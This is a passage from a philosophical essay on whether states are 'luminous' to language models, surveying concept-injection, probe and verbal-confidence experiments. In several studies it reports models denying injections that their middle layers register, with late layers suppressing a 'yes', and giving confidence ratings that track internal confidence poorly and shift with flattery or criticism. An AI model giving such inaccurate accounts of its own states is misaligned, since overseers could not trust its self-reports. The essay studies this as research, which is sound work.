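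The robot also has perfect access to its own reading. In Halpern's logic, an agent that reports something also reports that it reports it, and he acknowledges that this is a strong requirement. For a language model, we would have to ask whether the part that produces the report can detect the reading without any error of its own.

### Numbers with a smallest step

An ordinary computer program can check whether a stored number is at least 5 with one line of code and be right every time. If a model's reports about an activation depended on a check like that, and the model could know things at all, the condition being checked might well be luminous for it. But an ordinary language model has no such check built in between its activations and its reports. It has to learn to report its states through the same layers that do everything else.

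Having a smallest step between a computer's numbers isn't enough to avoid the argument. The cold morning also had a finite number of steps, 21.6 million. Bfloat16, a common number format for language models, has gaps of 1/32 between neighbouring numbers near 5, so it can't represent every step of 0.01. But an error of 0.2 still covers about six of those gaps. The smallest step would avoid the argument only if it were larger than the error.

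Rounding also introduces errors, which can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests the computer processes together in a batch.

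*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three small models. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically changed a model's activations by about 1%, or two to four of the format's smallest steps per number. In float16, which has three more binary digits of precision, the change was about an eighth as large. In float32, which is more precise still, two of the models gave identical activations for at least 99.9% of prompts.

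Khatri also trained 768 probes and checked whether each gave the same verdict on the same text when the batch size or number format changed. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, all for texts very close to the probe's boundary. In float32, none of 201,960 verdicts changed when only the batch size did. Developers can therefore remove all or nearly all of this error by using more precise number formats. But a probe, or a model judging its own states, can give the same verdict every time and still have its boundary in the wrong place.

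### Forcing a yes or a no

Perhaps a model can escape the argument because it has to answer yes or no. However gradually its activations change, its answer has to switch at some exact point. If it always switched at the boundary of the condition, the model would never give a false yes.

However, a sharp cut-off can be in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to answer yes or no to questions about validity. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases well by validity, scoring 0.887 out of a possible 1. But "yes" always scored higher than "no", so the model answered yes every time. Giving it four worked examples shifted the differences so that they fell on both sides of the cut-off, and its accuracy rose to 82%.

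Even a perfectly placed cut-off would make only the model's answer change sharply, and the scores behind that answer could still change gradually. Confidence-safety concerns how confident the model is just before it switches from yes to no. For a model to be luminous in the way Srinivasan allows, both its answer and its confidence would have to change suddenly at the boundary.

### The same input, the same answer

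A defender of luminosity might appeal to determinism instead. If a model's input determines its answer, the model couldn't have answered that input differently, so its correct answers may seem safe.

But safety also depends on what the model does in similar cases. If it always answers yes at 5.00, where yes is correct, and at 4.99, where yes is wrong, its answer at 5.00 isn't safe. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is consistent, but it would still show a temperature above freezing when the true temperature is just below it.

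A deterministic model's activations are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so there is no noise to compare an injection against. When deriving their formula, Fonseca Rivera and Africa therefore took Σ to describe how activations vary across different prompts, paraphrases and contexts. A detector has to distinguish an injection from this ordinary variation, even if each calculation is deterministic.

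Deployed models are often not deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be deterministic for a given batch but give a different result if the same request lands in another batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers can prevent this by replacing the relevant operations with versions that batch size doesn't affect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems with such operations produce outputs identical to the last bit. However, a model's answers can be repeatable and still change at the wrong point in the series.

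### Which cases are similar

Safety depends on which cases count as similar, and language models add some new kinds of case to consider. The same question could have been worded differently, the model could have randomly sampled a different token, or the request could have been processed in a batch with different requests.

Sampling, the random choice of tokens, looks like the clearest way a model could easily have answered differently. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature zero, the model should always produce the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it picks tokens at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that at 4.99 a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and "no" 60%. If it samples in proportion to these probabilities, it will give a false yes four times in ten, but at temperature zero it will always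 say no.

It would be odd if a developer could give a model more knowledge of itself just by lowering the temperature. Temperature affects only how the model picks a token after computing the scores, so the 40% tendency to say yes remains. Belief-safety may leave out this tendency if we count only the model's final answers as beliefs. Confidence-safety would include it, provided the probability reflects how confident the model is.

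Batching has a smaller direct effect, but it can grow as a model writes. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered the first token the model wrote for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for 25%. The probes' classifications changed for 12.9% of the texts where the model's output differed, but for at most 0.15% of those where it wrote the same tokens. So if a model writes out its reasoning before reporting on its own state, the other requests in its batch can affect its conclusion.

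The wording of the question can vary much more. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models with five questions, ranging from "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" to a request to run an internal diagnostic. If the same injection gets a yes to one question and a no to another, the yes could easily have been a no. That raises doubts about whether the model is always in a position to know about the injection, even if the yes was correct.

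Surrounding text can also keep a model from detecting an injection. In one trial, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected "dog" after a passage about loving cats, and the model reported no anomalies. When the text promoted a different concept from the injected one, the model detected 70% of injections at strength 2, compared with 94% in the ordinary test. If we count every context as similar, we may have to say that the model hardly ever knows that it carries an injection. But if we count only exact repetitions as similar, all of a deterministic model's true reports are safe, which makes knowledge too easy to attain.

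We don't need to settle this to build the gradual series. We can keep the question, the context and the temperature fixed and change only the strength, from 1.00 to 0.99. These two cases seem similar if any two different cases are.

### A steep curve is not a jump

Gemma's detection rate rises steeply, but this could happen without the sudden change in confidence that luminosity requires. The detection rate is a fraction of many trials, while confidence is something the model has in each trial. Suppose that for every concept, the model's confidence rises smoothly as the injection gets stronger, and the model says yes once its confidence passes 50%. If confidence reaches 50% at around strength 1 for most concepts, the detection rate will rise steeply there.

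The overall detection rate could rise gradually even if the model's confidence jumped from zero to 100% for each concept, as long as the jumps happened at different strengths. To tell whether confidence jumps or rises gradually, researchers would have to test one concept with one prompt while changing the strength in very small steps. The published curve is less steep than it looks. There are 150 steps of 0.01 between strengths 0.5 and 2, so a rise from zero to 94% averages about 0.6 percentage points per step.

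Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that the probability of detection within the trained Gemma's calculation was about 0.50 with an injection and 0.35 without one. These figures don't trace the probability step by step, but they suggest that a model can reliably say no when nothing has been injected while keeping a substantial tendency to say yes.

Turning a model's scores into probabilities doesn't produce jumps either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) gives the calculation for two possible answers. If *d* is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *e* is about 2.718. The probability changes fastest when the scores are equal, and even then a change of 0.01 in *d* changes it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

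Fu and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times on each of several types of chip. They found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely did. Borderline answers are therefore the most likely to change by accident.

A network could still produce something very close to a jump by magnifying small differences. Suppose it subtracts 4.995 from an activation, multiplies the result by 1,000 and uses that as *d*. An activation of 4.99 then gives *d* = −5 and a probability of less than 1%, while 5.00 gives *d* = 5 and a probability of more than 99%. But if the reading can be off by 0.2, the network magnifies that error too, which can shift *d* by up to 200 in either direction. It will give extremely confident answers near the boundary, and many of them will be wrong.

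So being a computer doesn't prevent a model from being luminous in some respect. It would need to read the state almost perfectly and change its confidence sharply at exactly the right point in every similar case. Developers might be able to build this in for one particular activation, but ordinary training gives us no reason to expect it, and Gemma failed to detect injections at strength 0.5 even after training aimed at detection. The disposition premise is therefore a reasonable but unproven assumption about current models, and finding such a sharp change in confidence for a particular state would refute it for that state.

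### Probability may not be confidence

Confidence in Williamson's sense is readiness to rely on a claim. We have so far treated the probability of "yes" as a rough measure of confidence, but a model's token probabilities may measure something other than this readiness.

One problem with first-token probabilities is that they depend on how the model words its answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models on replies such as "I detect an injected thought about {concept}" and "I do not detect any injected thoughts". Both begin with "I", so a high probability for that token doesn't indicate whether the model will report an injection.

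Another problem is that models learn probabilities for different purposes. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating a distribution from predicting a response. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we ask a model which way it will land next. A model that estimates the distribution should give "heads" a probability of 70%, while one that gives the best single answer should always say "heads" and so give it a probability near 100%. The second model needn't be any more confident about the coin. Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities in their answers, but a stated probability is a report, so we would have to ask whether it matches the model's confidence.

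*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a more radical argument, that models have no beliefs at all. A belief is correct if it is true, but on this argument a model's internal states are correct only if they help it predict its training text, whether or not the text is true. By contrast, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it is plausible that models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive. They warn that even if models do, researchers' methods for measuring that confidence may generally give false results.

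There is some evidence that a model's probabilities carry information about more than wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling its answers and considering what they mean. On several kinds of open-ended question, models trained only to predict text were remarkably well calibrated by this measure: their confidence matched how often they were right. This makes it a better measure than the probability of a single token. But good calibration, which Lottie's estimate of her chances in the lottery also had, doesn't show how ready a model is to rely on an answer.

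A better test would measure what a model does. Researchers could give it a task, tell it to ask for a fresh start if its activations carry an injection of strength 1 or more, and vary the strength in steps of 0.01. They could also vary the penalty for a fresh start, to see how much the model is willing to risk on its judgment. If it became gradually less willing to ask as the strength fell past 1, the argument from confidence-safety would apply to it. If its willingness dropped sharply between 1.00 and 0.99 however the researchers worded the task, the model might be luminous in this respect.

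## Whether a model's reports are tied to the states they report

The anti-luminosity argument could fail for a model if its confidence changes suddenly. It could also fail if there is a constitutive link between a state and the model's belief that it is in that state, because the model could not then go on believing this after the state had ended. Researchers can test for such a link in a model by measuring a state, asking the model about it and checking whether its answer matches the measurement, whereas in people we can only guess whether feelings and beliefs are linked in this way. But this test matters only if a model can know anything about its states, which philosophers dispute.

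### Can a model know its own states?

Cappelen and Dever think that language models can introspect, and may even do it better than people. They reject five objections. The first is that a model's training text gives it no direct route to knowledge of itself. The second is that what a model has learned is static, while its mental states would have to keep changing. The third is that reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, may distort a model's reports about itself. The fourth is that, by their own reports, models have no inner experience. The fifth is that models may only mimic language without understanding it. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that models' processing power and skill with patterns may give them a more sophisticated theory of mind than ours.

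If a model introspects by applying a theory of mind to itself, a better theory would make its judgments about itself more accurate, but it wouldn't tie those judgments to the states they are about. Someone who infers from her own behaviour that she must be jealous could be wrong. A model that introspects in this way would make mistakes over a narrower range of cases than we do, but the anti-luminosity argument would still apply within that range.

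Zakharova grants that models may have rich internal representations, but she argues that they don't introspect at all, partly because they lack a lasting subject. Introspection takes time, and she holds that a subject lasts through time only if its earlier and later mental states are connected in the right way, for example by memories and persisting beliefs. In a conversation with a model, she argues, the only connection is a written record that the model reads again at each step.

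If a model can't know anything, then nothing is luminous for it, just as being warm isn't luminous for a stone. We don't need Williamson's argument to show this. But a model without a lasting subject may still be able to know things. Luminosity concerns what a subject can know at a given time, and Zakharova acknowledges that some people will think a subject could introspect even if it existed only for a single pass through the layers. Such a brief subject could do very little to settle a question about itself, so it might miss even more of its states.

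Zakharova also argues that models' reports rest on the wrong kind of evidence. I may be unsure whether I am hungry or just nervous, but if I feel hungry, I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. She contrasts this with an experiment in Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which a model wrote something and then estimated its own temperature setting. The model was often right, but Zakharova points out that it could have judged another model's paragraph in the same way, so its method leaves room for doubt about whose temperature it detected.

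A report that rests only on text cannot be constitutively linked to the state it reports. A model could easily write the same paragraph at a temperature of 0.71 as at 0.70, and it would then have no basis for reporting the two temperatures differently. So nothing ensures that the model stops believing its temperature is above 0.70 at the point where that stops being true.

### What a model says and what it finds probable

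Other reports might draw on states that the text doesn't reveal. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests for this by measuring in two ways which of two nearly identical sentences a model prefers. Only one of the sentences is grammatical, as in "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. They also asked the model, using eight prompts, which sentence was better or whether a given sentence was acceptable. When a prompt offered both sentences, they tried both orders and averaged the results, in case the order affected the answer.

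They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 pairs of sentences. Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence, so the models seem to have understood the questions. The researchers then compared the methods on the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The strength of a model's preference under one method only weakly predicted the strength of its preference under the other. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship.

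Models trained on similar text tend to agree, so a high correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities wouldn't have shown that the model was using those probabilities to answer. The researchers therefore also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models, including near twins that differed only in their random starting point. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched its twin's, but they didn't. The result was the same when models had to choose the better continuation of a text, even when the text was nonsense or a random string of words and there was no right answer to agree on.

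These results are hard to reconcile with a constitutive link between string probabilities and answers. If a model's answers partly consisted in its own probabilities, a twin's probabilities should have matched those answers less well than the model's own did.

However, asking which sentence is better English is asking about English, not about the model. Evans observed that we find out what we believe by considering the world. A model could likewise decide that the first sentence is better and then add that it believes so. Its report would match its judgment, even if both differed from its string probabilities. The experiment therefore counts against a link between reports and string probabilities, but not against one between reports and judgments.

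*Looking Inward* found more encouraging evidence of self-knowledge. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. But the researchers had first trained the models to predict themselves, and the method failed on more complex tasks. A constitutive link wouldn't need to be created by training or disappear when the task got harder. The grammar experiment used only models from 2024, and larger closed models might do better, but that would show improved access rather than a constitutive link.

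### An injection that the model denies

The clearest evidence against a link comes from concept injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept such as love or bread into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a short, fixed exchange. Then they removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the model could detect one only through the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens and uses to process later ones.

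With no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how stored results carry information forward, and included the abstract of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

This is a problem for Zakharova's claim that only a written record connects one step of a conversation with the next. Here the written record was identical, yet something that happened at an earlier step changed a later answer. She could reply that a stored result isn't a memory or a belief, and so isn't the right kind of connection. But the model's report can't have depended only on public text.

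The signal was much stronger inside the model. Researchers can measure how probable each answer is at an earlier layer by applying the matrix that normally produces the final token scores. After an injection, the probability of "yes" measured this way approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that Lederman and Mahowald found similar late suppression in two larger models.

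So an injection can be present, and even push the middle of the network towards "yes", while the model's most likely answer is still "no". A defender of the link could reply that the link holds only for a subject who is doing all she can to settle the question. Perhaps a model given no explanation is like the woman engrossed in a film, who feels cold without believing it. The document would then be like a friend telling her to notice how she feels.

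That is a fair reply to the 0.3%, but a weaker one to the 39.9%, because "no" was still the more likely answer on average even with the explanation. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These figures average the model's accuracy on trials with an injection and on trials without one, so guessing would score 50%. If the document helps a model to attend, it is hard to see why Llama did worse than chance after reading it.

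A page of meaningless filler also raised Qwen's score, from 68% with no document to 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient. This question may be easier because a model can answer it from the concept's effects, without detecting that anyone interfered. But if noticing an injection were part of having one, filler text shouldn't affect whether the model notices.

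Injecting a concept seems to cause the model's middle layers to lean towards "yes" slightly later, and an effect can fail to follow its cause. The researchers injected concepts at layers 21 to 42, and the lean appeared only at around layer 48. So the model's belief could fail to follow the injection even if, as a defender might argue, the model believes that it carries an injection as soon as its middle layers lean towards "yes", and the final layers merely stop it from saying so. The lean also didn't always carry the right information. Even with the prompt that worked best for identifying concepts, readings at layer 62 almost always identified an injection of "programming" but never one of "cats" or "bread".

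### Stated and internal confidence

Beliefs seemed more promising than feelings for a defender of luminosity, and *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* offers two accounts of how sure we are that we hold a belief. If models fit the matching account, we might expect their stated confidence to rise and fall with their internal confidence. If they fit the all-or-nothing account, we might expect their stated confidence to have just two levels and to switch between them at a fixed level of internal confidence.

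These tests are rough, because a model that rates its answer 8 out of 10 is judging whether the answer is right, not whether it believes the answer. But if the rating doesn't follow the model's internal confidence, a report of belief probably wouldn't either.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen answer. When they averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions within each combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135. A model's ratings may therefore be higher on tasks where its internal confidence is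 higher, but they are a poor guide to which answers it is unsure of.

This counts against the matching account. Many models gave high ratings to almost everything, which doesn't fit the all-or-nothing account either. On that account, ratings are high when internal confidence is above a threshold and drop when it falls below, but a model that rates nearly all its answers 9 or 10 shows no such drop.

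The ratings also changed for reasons unrelated to the answer. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised them and made them follow internal confidence less closely. Zhang and colleagues told models to make their ratings reflect their final-layer probabilities, but this made no significant difference. So we can't easily blame the mismatch on a failure to tell models what their ratings should reflect.

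Researchers may still be comparing the ratings with the wrong internal quantity. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that the results depend on several measurement choices. For instance, the stated confidence and the token probability must both concern the answer the model gave, rather than the reference answer. Even a well-measured token probability may not be the quantity that a model's rating reports.

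Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model's activations just after its answer predict its stated confidence better than its token probabilities do. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break after the answer explained 38%. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so those activations can't be a response to the request. The model seems to evaluate its answer automatically and store the result.

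To test whether the rating depends on this evaluation, the researchers replaced the activations stored after a high-confidence answer with those stored after a low-confidence answer to a different question. The model's rating went down, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed.

This is good evidence that the rating depends on something inside the model, and not just on how people usually talk about confidence. But the dependence is causal, and it can be interrupted. Steering the model's confidence worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the position where the model gives its rating. When the researchers used a shorter prompt and stopped the later position from drawing on the line break, up to about 21% of ratings changed, compared with about 10% when they blocked an irrelevant position. The stored evaluation didn't change, so a model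 can keep its evaluation and give a different rating.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the signals for accuracy and for stated confidence lie at right angles in the residual stream. One can therefore change without the other, so a model could become less likely to be right, and contain a signal of this, without stating any less confidence.

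Developers can bring a model's reports and its states closer together. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a way to train models to state a confidence as close as possible to their chance of being right. If an answer has a 0.667 probability of being correct, the model should state 67%. But Gemma stores an evaluation of its answers without this training, so having the evaluation can't consist in reporting it accurately. This counts against a defender who might say that a link produced by training could be constitutive, since evolution produced our own link between feelings and beliefs. The training also targets accuracy about the answer, not about the model's internal state.

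Training a model to make one kind of report wouldn't necessarily improve its other reports. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a model trained to count the places where researchers have copied the residual stream from one token to the next. The model might become excellent at counting copies without getting better at noticing its other states. If this is right, developers who wanted a model to report several states would have to tie its reports to each state separately.

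### Answers that make themselves true

Injections, string probabilities and stored evaluations can all exist without a report, so they have no constitutive link to one. But some conditions consist in the report itself. Suppose we ask a model whether it is now answering yes. If it says yes, it is answering yes, and if it says no, it isn't, so either answer would be true. The link between this condition and the report is therefore constitutive.

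This is enough to satisfy belief-safety, if we treat the answer as the model's belief. Confidence-safety is harder to satisfy. Suppose we change the prompt in tiny steps, so that the probability of "yes" falls gradually from 90% to 10%, and the model always gives the likelier answer. It answers yes at 50.1% and no at 49.9%, although at 49.9% it is almost as inclined to answer yes as before. If this inclination counts as confidence that it is answering yes, the model doesn't know at 50.1% that it is answering yes.

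Once a model has written its answer, the answer becomes part of its input. A competent model can then read back whether it wrote "yes" or "no" and be nearly certain which it was. No token lies halfway between the two, so the model's confidence that it wrote "yes" can jump exactly where the answer changes. Srinivasan allows that a jump like this can make a condition luminous, so "has just answered yes" may be luminous for a language model.

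However, the condition is trivial, because anyone who reads the conversation can tell that the answer was yes without access to the model's activations. The model may even be unable to tell that the answer was its own. Developers can write the start of a model's answer for it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with the words "The answer is". If they had also written "yes", a model that relied only on the text could have mistaken their answer for its own.

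A defender could try to extend this kind of luminosity to more interesting states by defining them in terms of what a model says. If we stipulated that a model's confidence is whatever number it states, its reports of its confidence would always be right. But criticism in the prompt would then count as making a model more confident in its answer, and a model that rated a wild guess 10 out of 10 would count as certain. We might also be unable to predict from the number whether the model would stand by its answer when challenged, which is one of the main reasons for asking.

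A more useful definition would count a model as believing a claim if it would answer yes at least half the time across many wordings of the question. This is closer to what we normally mean by belief, but it brings back the gradual series, because the share of yes answers can fall slowly from 60% to 40%. A model that reported its belief by answering the question once would also often be wrong. At a share of 60%, it would have the belief but deny it four times in ten.

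The model could get better evidence by answering the question 1,000 times and counting the yes answers. That would work well if the true share of yes answers were 60%, but not if it were close to the 50% boundary. At 50.5%, the model would have the belief but would still count fewer than 500 yes answers more than a third of the time.

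## How far from the boundary models miss their own states

The anti-luminosity argument predicts ignorance only near a boundary. For the woman on the cold morning, that means around half past eight, not at dawn. So if models missed only faint injections, the argument could explain most of what they miss.

In experiments, however, models often miss injected concepts that are strong enough to affect what they write, and they almost always miss some concepts at a strength where they almost always notice others.

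### Strong injections that go unnoticed

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, designed the experiment that most later work copies. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Each injected direction represented one of 50 randomly chosen words. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered.

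Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported noticing an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when Lindsey injected them about two-thirds of the way through the network. When he injected them later, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without noticing that anything had happened, or noticed only after it had said the word. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths the model typically denied detecting anything, which is roughly what we would expect from the anti-luminosity argument.

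But Lindsey also found that the model missed some concepts at injection strengths where it noticed others. In one trial, when Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The injection was strong enough to change the subject of the answer, so it is hard to call it too faint to notice.

When Lindsey made the injections very strong, the models became absorbed in the concept and stopped answering the question. At still higher strengths, they produced garbled text. In the cold-morning example, knowledge becomes more secure further from the boundary, but here moving far enough away destroys it, much as someone might become so cold that she is delirious and can no longer consider how she feels. That would be a failure of luminosity, but explaining it doesn't require a gradual series.

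The layer of an injection can matter as much as its strength. The released OLMo model scored 89.6% in the nine-sentence test with injections at layer 0, but Rubin and colleagues found that it scored only 37.7% with injections of the same strength at layer 6. A model's score at one layer therefore doesn't show how well it would find the same injection at another.

### The same strength, from 0% to 100%

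The best evidence about individual concepts comes from Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, running 100 trials per concept, always at layer 37 of 62 and at strength 4. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average, with no false alarms, but the detection rate varied widely between concepts. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

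Chance alone doesn't explain that spread. If every concept had the same 38.2% chance of detection, about 95% of them would have been detected between 29 and 48 times in 100 trials. And if the model had even a 3% chance of detecting a concept, it would miss it in all 100 trials only about one time in 20. So for most of those 63 concepts, the model was almost certain to miss the injection in any given trial.

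The concepts that Gemma detected most often tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as garlic (100%), chocolate (99%) and trees (97%). It never detected silk, pillows, mirrors or irony. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 instead did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so the pattern probably depends on the model and not on anything general about concepts.

A strength of 4 might be a weak injection for silk even though it is a strong one for garlic, but two findings suggest that the 63 missed concepts were not all boundary cases. First, the vectors did differ in length, typically by about a fifth from the average, but Macar and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation for which concepts the model detected. Second, some of the missed injections left traces in the model's answers. After an injection of "mirrors", Gemma denied detecting anything and went on to discuss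 the limits of self-perception. After "irony", it compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. Silk left no visible trace, so it is harder to rule out that silk was a boundary case.

A better reason not to count these as boundary cases is that Gemma didn't believe it carried an injection. By contrast, the woman on the cold morning lacks knowledge at half past eight because she might easily have made the same judgment a moment later and been wrong. For Gemma, the cases most similar to an injection of silk at strength 4 are injections of silk at 3.99 and 4.01. If it had answered yes with full confidence at all three strengths, it would have been right each time, so the belief it lacked would not have been unsafe.

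The argument doesn't fix the width of the boundary region, so someone could still claim that the region for silk is very wide. But then saying that Gemma is near the boundary would mean little more than saying that it is bad at detecting silk, and would no longer explain why it is bad at this.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

A model can also notice an injection but misidentify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. But the highest rate at which Qwen named the right concept at any layer was 13.9% of trials, and for Llama it was 12.9%.

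Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection. But there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The detection rates leave out incoherent answers, which were common at some layers and injection strengths.

Lederman and Mahowald found that the models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partly detected the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean". They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is.

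Two further experiments support this. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made it look as if Qwen had already said the injected word, by replacing its opening "Ok." with, for example, "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when they were made at middle and later layers, its answers contained the right word much less often. So the injection seems to help Qwen name a concept partly by making the word more likely as Qwen writes, rather than through Qwen recognising the concept beforehand.

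Safety helps to distinguish these reports. Suppose researchers injected the concept "apple" and Qwen correctly reported a thought about apples. It would often have said the same after an injection of "ocean" or "bread", so it wouldn't know what the thought was about. A report of "bread" is better evidence, because Qwen seldom says "bread" when the concept is something else. A correct report of "bread" could therefore be safe even if the injection merely made Qwen more likely to say the word, since the working standard for knowledge doesn't depend on how the report came about.

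Qwen's errors, like Gemma's misses, occur far from the boundary. An injection of "ocean" is not close to the boundary between carrying an ocean injection and carrying an apple injection. Researchers could build a series between the two by gradually turning one vector into the other, and the anti-luminosity argument would apply in the middle of that series, but Qwen makes its errors at the ends.

A more serious worry is that injections simply make models agree to strange claims. Lindsey, and later Lederman and Mahowald, found little sign of this when they asked ordinary questions whose answer was obviously no. Lederman and Mahowald then tried questions more like the one used to test detection. At one layer and strength where detection was high, the injected Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into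 a cow. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they themselves had.

At those layers, we can't treat a yes answer as evidence of self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on a smaller set of layers and strengths, where the models answered yes more often about themselves than in any control. I would lower the headline figures for the same reason, though nobody has worked out by how much.

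Other evidence suggests that the models detect more than they report. In trials where the models coherently answered no, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. The later layers then suppressed this effect, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found in a smaller Qwen model. A general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the effect, because injections made the middle layers favour "no" when Lederman and Mahowald asked unrelated questions.

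### Is the model detecting its own state?

Singh and colleagues think experiments like these may not show introspection. A model that can tell when something about a conversation is odd would pass Lindsey's test, because only the trials with an injection are odd. To separate introspection from this ability to detect oddness, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt itself was odd. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

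Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B distinguished injections from ordinary trials well when they had only two answers to choose from, but they also classified odd prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, so that the models could say whether someone had manipulated the text, their internal states or neither. Llama performed near chance and favoured "internal states", while Gemma mostly answered "neither". A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, rarely reported anything, and its few reports didn't distinguish between the two kinds of interference.

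This is good evidence against the claim that these models recognise injections *as* injections. It bears less directly on luminosity, because a model could mistake odd prompts for injections and still know about every injection, provided the two are quite unlike each other. Likewise, the dental patient who mistakes the drill for pain could still know about every pain.

A prompt that tells a model to be obsessed with bread presumably makes the bread direction strong in its activations, as injecting the concept of bread does. If the two cases are similar in this way, a model that reports an injection in both doesn't know about the injection even when there is one. It might still know something weaker, such as that bread is unusually prominent in its processing. So whether a model knows its own state can depend on which of these conditions researchers are asking about.

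Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2025, which uses a model's ordinary activations instead of injections. In the test, researchers show Llama 3.1 8B short sentences about everyday conduct, some of which describe wrongdoing. They train a probe on the model's activations to tell the two kinds apart, use it to score each sentence, and split the sentences into two groups by score. Then they show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label a new one. The model does well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

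However, the label mostly reflects whether the sentence describes something wrong, which a model can work out by reading it. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before they trained the probe. The new probe still picked out a direction in the activations, but one that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

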